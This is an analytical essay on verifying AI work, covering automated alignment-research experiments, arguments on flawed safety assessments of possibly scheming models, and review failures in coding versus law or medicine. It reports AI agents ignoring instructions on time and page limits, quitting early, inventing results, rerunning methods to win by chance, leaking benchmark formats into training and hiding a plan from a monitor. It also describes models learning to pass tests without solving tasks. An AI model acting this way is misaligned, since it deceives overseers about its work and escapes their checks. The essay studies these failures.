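Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper claiming that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

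AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections. In one self-review, an agent noted that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that no measure would work. The agents never recommended acceptance in their self-reviews across fifteen rounds of revision. They responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient external AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

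The first section's formula for residual error assumes that somebody fixes every error a check catches. But fixing the faults in these papers required a new experiment or a different idea, which the agents couldn't supply. It's also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. But both agents ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and page limits, and one declared itself finished seven hours early, shortly after another rejection. That resembles the skipped work Greenblatt describes.

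Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. In a repeat of the question about tables, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, though it used real shifted data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

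These reviews caught the bad work, but they took days of effort from people who had already spent months on the same question. When someone delegates research because no one has studied the question yet, no such reviewer exists.

### Ten failures with measurable scores

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with much better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave these automated researchers ten known faults to reduce in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user words a harmful request so that the model complies.

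Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using benchmark data. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

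share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. Closing half the gap on both gives 0.5. Closing 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other gives only 0.3, although the ordinary average is still 0.5. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, which discouraged agents from improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

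Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, tried the methods on larger models, and audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and scores the response. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to the larger models, and the trained models showed less of the bad behaviour in almost every audit comparison. But the faults did not disappear. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

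Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was chosen from about 150.

Even with clear scores, methods with side effects passed. To pass, a method had to avoid significantly reducing the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But the tests were so small that a method could fail only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

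Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt. Opus 4.8 confirmed which suspicious attempts were cheating, so a blind spot in the model could affect both the work and the check, and the true rate may be higher.

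Both studies used the same model, so the contrast between them is probably due in large part to the difference in tasks. People had already done much of the difficult thinking for Anthropic's agents. They chose the faults, picked benchmarks for each, inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses per benchmark, and decided what to hide. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to work out for themselves what evidence would answer the question. AI research, like software, therefore varies in how easy it is to check.

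### How reassuring papers could add up to a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider research for which nobody can write such a benchmark. They imagine each generation of AI agents helping to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates the chance that the new system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong.

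The argument depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what can be inferred from a test result about behaviour outside the test. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as its answers to questions about honesty. Someone must then judge how well those answers predict what the system would do with real power.

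Another difficulty is combining evidence that isn't independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor starts by giving a new model a 50 per cent chance of scheming. Ten papers then each report that the model passed a test that a safe model would always pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

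Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the theory is wrong, in which case any model would pass. A scheming model would then pass all ten tests about 10 per cent of the time, and the chance that this model is scheming would be about 9 per cent. An assessor who overlooked the shared theory would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than 90.

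Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be harder to catch in research done by AI. Agents with the same training may make the same errors across hundreds of papers, which people would have to review quickly. Training agents on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make errors that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Eventually the agents' arguments could become too difficult for people to follow.

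Adding reviewers may do little to catch errors of this kind. If two reviewers each catch 20 per cent of the serious errors, independently of each other, together they catch 36 per cent. If they both miss the same errors, the total stays at 20 per cent.

Science usually corrects such mistakes over time. One commenter on Greenblatt's post points out that a strategy memo nobody can judge today may be easy to judge in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected bad ideas in physics and other fields, but they worry that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

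The argument doesn't establish how common such errors are. Its authors say that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, and the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned did not fool either expert. But these studies would not include errors that nobody detected, so the absence of such errors is weak evidence that they are rare.

### Automating the testable research first

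The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had proposed a way around much of this problem in an April 2025 essay. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, success means that a number goes up, as in Anthropic's experiment. In what he calls normal science, researchers have to interpret results but can test an interpretation with another experiment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing.

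Carlsmith suggests automating the first two kinds of alignment research and using that labour to improve checks on the third. AI agents could run many experiments on ways to help people judge difficult work, such as splitting a question into smaller ones. They could also gather evidence about the AI researchers themselves, by studying how far a model's good behaviour on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks that they can't, or by examining the model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty.

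His immediate goal is an AI system that matches top human experts at alignment research rather than far exceeds them. Reviewers would therefore review work about as difficult as their colleagues', but they would have less reason to assume that the author was trying to do a good job. He is cautiously optimistic that building such a system doesn't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but he calls failure "unfortunately plausible".

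Anthropic's experiment supports the first step, since agents made real progress where people could measure it. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is less encouraging about the next step, because its two questions were normal science in Carlsmith's sense and the agents couldn't answer them. But Carlsmith's argument is mainly about whether people can *evaluate* such work, and the experts did that without difficulty. Nearly good papers would be harder to evaluate, and the disagreements between NeurIPS committees suggest that a single round of ordinary review would often misjudge them.

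A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that normal science also depends on conceptual work. He had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found very different figures. Somebody has to work out what each experiment measured before the figures are useful. Carlsmith's essay allows for this, because rival interpretations often predict different results in further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues make a point similar to the commenter's about alignment research, that even an automated search for bad behaviour requires judgements about what to look for and how to read the results.

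The plan is most doubtful at the step from testable to untestable research. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests, while those tuned on several did. They could discover this only because they had kept another benchmark hidden. Nobody has a hidden benchmark for whether a future system will betray people once it has the power to do so. Carlsmith restates one critic's argument that developers can't penalise an AI system in training for taking over, since by then it is too late. He proposes using questions with known answers to test methods of judging research, in the hope that the lessons transfer, though he concedes that such answers are scarce in the fields most like conceptual research.

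Carlsmith agrees that research to make AI systems more capable could be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because more of it consists of raising a numerical score. Companies could then have much stronger systems before the improved checks were ready, so he considers restraint in building such systems extremely important.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two experiments that could show how well people judge research of this kind. In one, an AI system would hide errors in a collection of papers, and people would try to find them with help from other AI systems. In the other, non-specialists would answer questions that specialists can answer reliably, to see how much AI assistance improves the non-specialists' judgement. If people found most of the planted errors even when they had to weigh dozens of related papers, Carlsmith's plan would look much safer. If they found the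 errors in individual papers but still drew the wrong conclusion from the whole collection, better checks on each paper would not be enough.

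## The case that coding's review failures are peculiar to coding

Lawyers, doctors and researchers have missed errors in AI work, as programmers have, but the causes can differ. The company that doubled its code output may have reviewed less because its engineers were merging far more changes, most of which they could undo. Neither reason applies to a lawyer who files one brief a week. The more that software's weak review results from conditions other fields don't share, the weaker the best-case argument is.

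### Code that meets its specification and is still wrong

Timbs, in *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*, argues that people confuse checking code against a written rule with checking that the rule is right and will stay right as the world changes. Programmers have excellent tools for the first, but those tools can't do the second. In his example, a product manager asks only that users be able to save their work. An engineer then has to decide what happens if a save fails halfway, whether saving works offline, how long the program keeps retrying, and whose version wins when two people edit at once. A coding agent has to make the same decisions, and a reviewer who sees passing tests may not notice that there was anything to decide. A complete specification written in advance would solve this, but Timbs thinks writing one is the hard part of engineering, and that programmers learn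 much of what belongs in it only by building the system.

The computer scientist Peter Naur gave an older reason why code is hard to judge. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He calls this understanding a theory, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which real-world activity each part handles and why it is written as it is, and can see how a requested feature resembles something the program already does. Naur thinks documents can't fully convey this theory, because no set of rules can capture how programmers recognize such resemblances.

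His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers had written and a second group wanted to extend to handle a slightly larger language. The second group received the annotated code, written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed them at length. The original programmers spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years, one of the original programmers learned that the design was still visible but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

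Naur's view suggests that reviewers of agents' code face an unusual handicap. Many different changes to a program can produce the right behaviour, but only someone who has the program's theory can tell which of them fit its design. He says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people go on using it, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". If an agent wrote most of the program, perhaps nobody ever had the theory. Reviewers whose colleagues couldn't explain their own pull requests were already in a similar position.

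Naur's evidence is two cases he had seen or heard about, both from before 1985. His strictest claim is also about how well people can modify a program, and finding faults may take less understanding. AI reviewers have found most of the known bugs in open-source projects they didn't help write. The Bun port doesn't test Naur's claim, because the person supervising the agents had written the original program.

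The best reply to both writers is that other fields have the same gap and fewer tools for catching other mistakes. A supply contract can be clear and consistent and still give away a right that the client needs. A lawyer can detect this only by knowing the client's business, and has no compiler or test suite to remove simpler mistakes first. *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) makes a similar comparison with production engineering, the neighbouring job of keeping live computer systems running. An agent can immediately test a small program it has written, but not its redistribution of a busy database across servers, because the right action depends on current traffic, other faults in progress and what colleagues did a few minutes ago. A change that is correct on a normal day can be catastrophic during a partial outage. Some of the job, such as forecasting how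 much capacity a system will need, is easy to check, but Beckett doesn't consider that its core.

Timbs accepts that software isn't uniquely hard and groups it with other kinds of engineering. He does more damage to the best-case argument by arguing that data entry, administrative workflows and large parts of accounting are easier, because an institution has already settled most of the rules. If he is right, weak review in software is no reason to expect worse review in bookkeeping, though it could still be a reason to expect it in law, medicine or research, where someone usually has to work out what a good answer would be.

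The handicap Naur describes affects fewer other kinds of work than the one Timbs describes. It matters most for work that other people will keep changing for years, such as programs and some contracts and medical protocols. A legal brief is finished once the lawyer files it, so its reviewer needn't ask whether the next person can extend it.

### Changes that a team can undo

Light review may be the right policy when a team can detect and reverse its mistakes quickly. Many software teams first release a change to a small share of users and compare the results statistically with those of the old version before releasing it more widely. Beckett calls this the industry's partial answer to actions that nobody can verify in advance.

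Suppose a faulty change costs $10,000 an hour when it reaches all users. If the team releases it to 1 per cent of users and reverts it after half an hour, the loss is $50. Releasing it to everyone for the same time would lose $5,000. With the first section's values for code, a 20 per cent chance of a serious error and an 80 per cent detection rate, human review before release saves an average of $8 in the first case and $800 in the second, so a review that costs $20 of an engineer's time is worthwhile only in the second. These figures are invented, but they show that a fall in human review needn't be neglect. The team may have moved its check to after the release, where a count of reviewed pull requests wouldn't include it. Surgeons can't limit the harm from a mistake by trying an operation on a small part of a patient first, so light review in software would reveal little about how carefully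 a hospital checks.

The calculation holds only if somebody notices the fault and reverting the change stops the damage. Reverting a change cannot recover leaked data, and leaks often go unnoticed. In early 2026 the security firm Wiz examined Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and chat. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a misconfigured database let outsiders read and change all of the site's data. The database held 1.5 million authentication tokens (which work like passwords for the agents), 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. One of Wiz's researchers told Fortune (2026) that the site was "completely vibe-coded with zero human touch", meaning that AI had written it without anyone examining the code. Wiz had found the same flaw in many other applications built this way.

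SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moltbook's team secured the data within hours of hearing from Wiz. That is as fast as a defender of light review could reasonably expect, and the site could also have cancelled the tokens. But no fix could recover messages and addresses that someone had already copied. Wiz showed that outsiders could access the data, which doesn't prove that anyone stole it. And a single site that skipped human review altogether can't show how often such flaws occur.

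GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys. According to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, it found such secrets in 3.2 per cent of public commits (saved sets of changes) that Claude Code helped write in 2025, compared with 1.5 per cent of commits overall. Claude Code may not be the cause, because its users may be more likely to build programs that need keys for AI services, and leaks of secrets tied to those services rose 81 per cent that year.

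Reverting a commit doesn't remove a leaked password, because the history that lets a team restore an earlier version also keeps the deleted password. The owner has to cancel the password, and often nobody does. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 per cent still worked. Most of these leaks predate coding agents, so they are evidence about how software teams behave in general.

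Operational mistakes can also take a long time to undo. Beckett recalls a 2017 failure of Amazon's storage service, in which an operator mistyped part of a command and removed far more servers than intended. Two other parts of the service depended on those servers and took hours to restart.

Reversibility is therefore a good reason to review a change to a page's layout lightly, but a poor reason to do the same for a change to how a site stores customer data. If teams examined storage changes far more closely than layout changes, reversibility would explain much of software's weak review. A company could check this by comparing the review shares for the two kinds of change.

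### The volume of changes

Agents have so far done more work in software than in any other field. In Anthropic's sample from early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting tool calls inflates software's share, because a coding agent that edits the same file 30 times makes 30 calls, while an agent in another field may finish its task in two. But agents' share of programming is growing quickly. In a later study, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

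On this account, software reviewers are failing because they have a workload that few other professions have faced. A radiologist or auditor with a normal caseload might check every case.

The obvious reply is that the reviewing load will spread to other fields as agents do. If so, the share of work that gets reviewed will be affected in the same way however hard the work is to check. Suppose a developer has ten hours a week for reviewing and each pull request takes half an hour. The developer can review all of 20 pull requests, but only half of 40. A lawyer with the same ten hours who needs two hours for each contract can review all of five contracts, but only half of ten. In any job where reviewers have no time to spare, doubling the output halves the share reviewed unless somebody adds reviewing time or reads faster.

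Mathematicians and courts already have more AI-assisted work to read, but the load won't grow everywhere, because the amount of some kinds of work is naturally limited. The number of mammograms depends on how many women attend screening, and reading them faster with AI doesn't create more. But a software company usually has a long list of features it would like to build. The volume argument should therefore apply to papers, court filings, marketing copy and reports, and much less to scans or operations.

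### Training against tests

Developers train coding models against automated tests, and the models may learn to pass the tests without doing the task. Timbs notes that a fix that adds a special case for user 543 can pass the same tests as one that corrects the underlying cause. He accepts that also rewarding speed or simplicity would help, but this only adds more of the specification to the reward, and the model can still exploit whatever is missing.

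Coding's review failures may be peculiar to coding because models trained against automated tests can learn to exploit them. In a field without such tests, errors should be ordinary mistakes, some of them obvious, while the errors left in code are the ones that the tests used in training did not catch. If so, the tests that make software look easy to verify also cause part of the gap between passing them and solving the problem.

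But developers also train models on open-ended work without automated tests, using scores from human graders or other AI systems, and a model can learn to satisfy those graders too. Suppose a model makes 20 serious errors per 100 legal memos, ten of them obvious and ten subtle. Graders notice 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, and training removes exactly the errors they notice, leaving one obvious error and eight subtle ones. If a lawyer as perceptive as the graders reviews the memos, training reduces the number of errors that reach clients from 9 per 100 memos to 6.5, but it also reduces the share of errors that the lawyer catches from 55 per cent to 28 per cent.

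Real graders may be worse than the lawyer. Beckett doubts that training on human ratings would work well for production engineering. The engineers responsible for a system are the people who can judge decisions about it, but their time is very expensive, and they may have to wait hours for the outcome. A developer who used cheaper graders would presumably reward good presentation more than good decisions.

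Greenblatt also saw cheating most often on very hard tasks that nobody could score clearly, but a narrower version of the argument still holds. An agent can run a test suite hundreds of times during a task and revise its work until everything passes, so it can overfit to the tests even if its training was perfect. Lawyers and doctors mostly don't give agents a check they can use without limit, but they will if they let agents consult an AI reviewer.

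### Confidence in AI across occupations

The mechanisms so far concern the work or the model. Review may also be weak because people trust AI and so don't check its work, which could happen in any job. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University looked for this across occupations in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described up to three real tasks, for a total of 936. Fewer than one in five of the people worked in computing or mathematics. The others included office staff, teachers, traders, a nurse and a pharmacist.

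For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically. They also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI system's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it and in their ability to evaluate the output. They reported thinking critically for 555 of the tasks, or 59 per cent.

Lee and colleagues then estimated how each rating related to critical thinking with the other ratings held constant. The coefficient for confidence in AI was −0.69, so each extra point went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If a task otherwise had a 59 per cent chance, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 42 per cent. Each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output went with odds about a third higher.

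The first result suggests that trust reduces checking outside coding too. The second is weak evidence for a premise of the best-case argument, that people don't check more when checking is harder. The survey suggests that if people feel less able to evaluate a legal opinion than a spreadsheet, they would be less likely to examine the opinion critically. But this association only just reached statistical significance, and a person's confidence is a poor measure of how hard the task is to check.

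Participants' explanations fit this reading. Fifty-eight participants described trouble inspecting the AI system's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. Others said they had no time, including a sales representative who could lose her job if she missed a daily quota. Fifty-five mentioned tasks they considered too trivial to need critical thought, and that judgement may often have been sensible.

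The survey has serious limits. All the answers are self-reports, and Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking. The survey also counted setting goals and improving prompts as critical thinking, along with verification. It didn't count errors, so it can't show whether the people who trusted AI most were wrong to. Lee and colleagues don't claim that confidence causes people to think less, and a third factor, such as how routine a task is, could explain both. Of the participants, 72 per cent were under 35, and all were fluent English speakers.

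The survey also did not compare programmers with all other workers. Its only occupational comparison grouped computing with office work, sales, finance and the arts as jobs at high risk of automation. It found no clear difference between that group and the rest. The survey is therefore evidence that a cause of weak checking exists in many occupations, but it doesn't show in which of them people check least.

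### Licences and liability

Most programmers don't need a licence, and a programmer whose code fails rarely pays for the damage, whereas a doctor or lawyer can lose the right to practise. One of Lee and colleagues' participants, a pharmacist, used ChatGPT to help with a record of her professional training. She double-checked it because a reviewer would see it and she might otherwise be suspended. More generally, 116 of the 319 participants said they thought critically partly to avoid harmful consequences. A licence also makes it harder to leave checking to someone else. A participant who wrote marketing campaigns didn't verify the output because another part of her team did that, but a lawyer couldn't use that excuse in court.

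Naur also complained that companies treated programmers as replaceable parts of a production line, and argued that they needed permanent positions and a status like that of engineers or lawyers. He was concerned that a program's theory is lost when the people who have it leave. A family doctor who has treated someone for 20 years may be better placed to notice an odd recommendation than a developer who joined the project last month.

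Whether liability makes people check AI work depends on the chance that someone will discover an error and trace it to them. Suppose one AI-assisted filing in 20 contains an invented case, and courts fine the lawyer $3,000 for one in ten of those filings. Looking up the citations then saves the lawyer $15 per filing on average, which wouldn't pay for half an hour of work. If instead one in 100 of the filings with an invented case ended a career worth $1 million, the lookup would save $500. The fine is close to the median for sanctioned lawyers, but the other figures are hypothetical. They suggest that a small chance of losing a licence can matter more than a fairly common fine, if the professional believes the threat is real.

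Comparing the share of work that people review in each field is a better test of how much they check than comparing rules alone. This share is easy to measure in software because each pull request leaves a record of who reviewed it and what they wrote. A signature on a brief or a prescription identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't show how long that person spent reading the document. No published study seems to give a review share for AI-assisted work in a licensed profession, so the claim that people in these professions check more remains untested.

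Related evidence is mixed. Breast screening programs that use two readers do more checking than most software teams, but they don't rely on each doctor's fear of a lawsuit. By their own account, developers of safety-critical software were no more careful about approving their agents' actions, despite the higher stakes.

### Delegating less where checking is hard

People who find AI work hard to check could delegate less to AI, as Anthropic suggested for law, medicine and finance. If they did, few errors could get through, and the problem that the best-case argument predicts would be small.

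Delegating less reduces the total number of errors, but it doesn't necessarily raise the share that checking catches, which is what the argument concerns. That share rises only if people keep the tasks that are hardest to check. Suppose a law firm has 100 documents to write. Forty are routine, and a lawyer would catch 80 per cent of the serious errors in an AI system's drafts. In the other 60, a lawyer would catch 30 per cent. If the firm delegates all 100 and serious errors are equally common in both groups, its lawyers would catch 50 per cent overall. If it delegates only the routine ones, they would catch 80 per cent, the same as in the first section's example for code. With these invented figures, a field whose work is much harder to check overall could still verify its delegated work as well as coding does.

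In software, trust has grown alongside visible results. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the success rate is weak evidence of quality. Still, developers can run the code and notice when it fails. Where users rarely learn that an answer was wrong, trust could grow slowly, as Anthropic expects, or quickly, because users see little reason to withdraw it.

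The adoption figures from early 2026 are consistent with slow delegation, since finance was among the fields with only a few per cent of agents' tool calls. But programmers built the first agents for their own use, and figures from one winter can't show whether people in other fields are wary of delegating or simply started later. Tool calls also don't include a doctor or lawyer who pastes a question into a chatbot. If Anthropic is right, agents' share of the work in law, medicine and finance should keep growing more slowly than it did in software at the same stage, even once equally good products exist.

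People sometimes delegate work to AI before they can check it, as hospitals did when they adopted Epic's sepsis model. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study sometimes used AI because they couldn't do a task well themselves. One, for example, doubted their ability to write legal letters. When they did this, they tended to accept the output by default. They were delegating the tasks they were least able to check, the opposite of what the law firm in the example does. Professionals may choose what to delegate more carefully than people working outside their expertise, but one attraction of AI is that it can do what its user can't.

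### Which causes should carry over

The last three rows of the table concern conditions that might make people in other fields check better than programmers do.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Whether it should carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Work meets its specification but not the need | Requirements that nobody has written down | Yes, to law, medicine and research; less to bookkeeping and data entry |
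| Reviewers lack the theory behind the work | Long-lived work that new people keep changing | Partly, to contracts and protocols; hardly to a single brief |
| Teams skip review because they can revert | Faults that show quickly and damage that stops on reversal | Rarely; it also fails in software for leaked data |
| Output outgrows reviewing time | Cheap production and demand for more of the product | Yes, to papers, filings and reports; little to scans or operations |
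| Training teaches models to satisfy the check | A test or grader that misses some errors | Yes, though repeated overfitting during a task needs a check the agent can rerun |
| Trust in AI reduces checking | Users who believe the system is capable | Probably; the survey found the association across a mixed group of occupations |
| Liability encourages checking | Errors that others discover and trace, and penalties that outweigh the effort | Unknown without measured review shares |
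| People delegate less where checking is hard | Users who can tell which tasks they can't check, and who keep those tasks | Doubtful for people working outside their expertise; unknown for professionals |
| An opponent or second reader looks for mistakes | Someone with a reason to find them and the means to do so | Only to contested filings, double-read scans and similar work |
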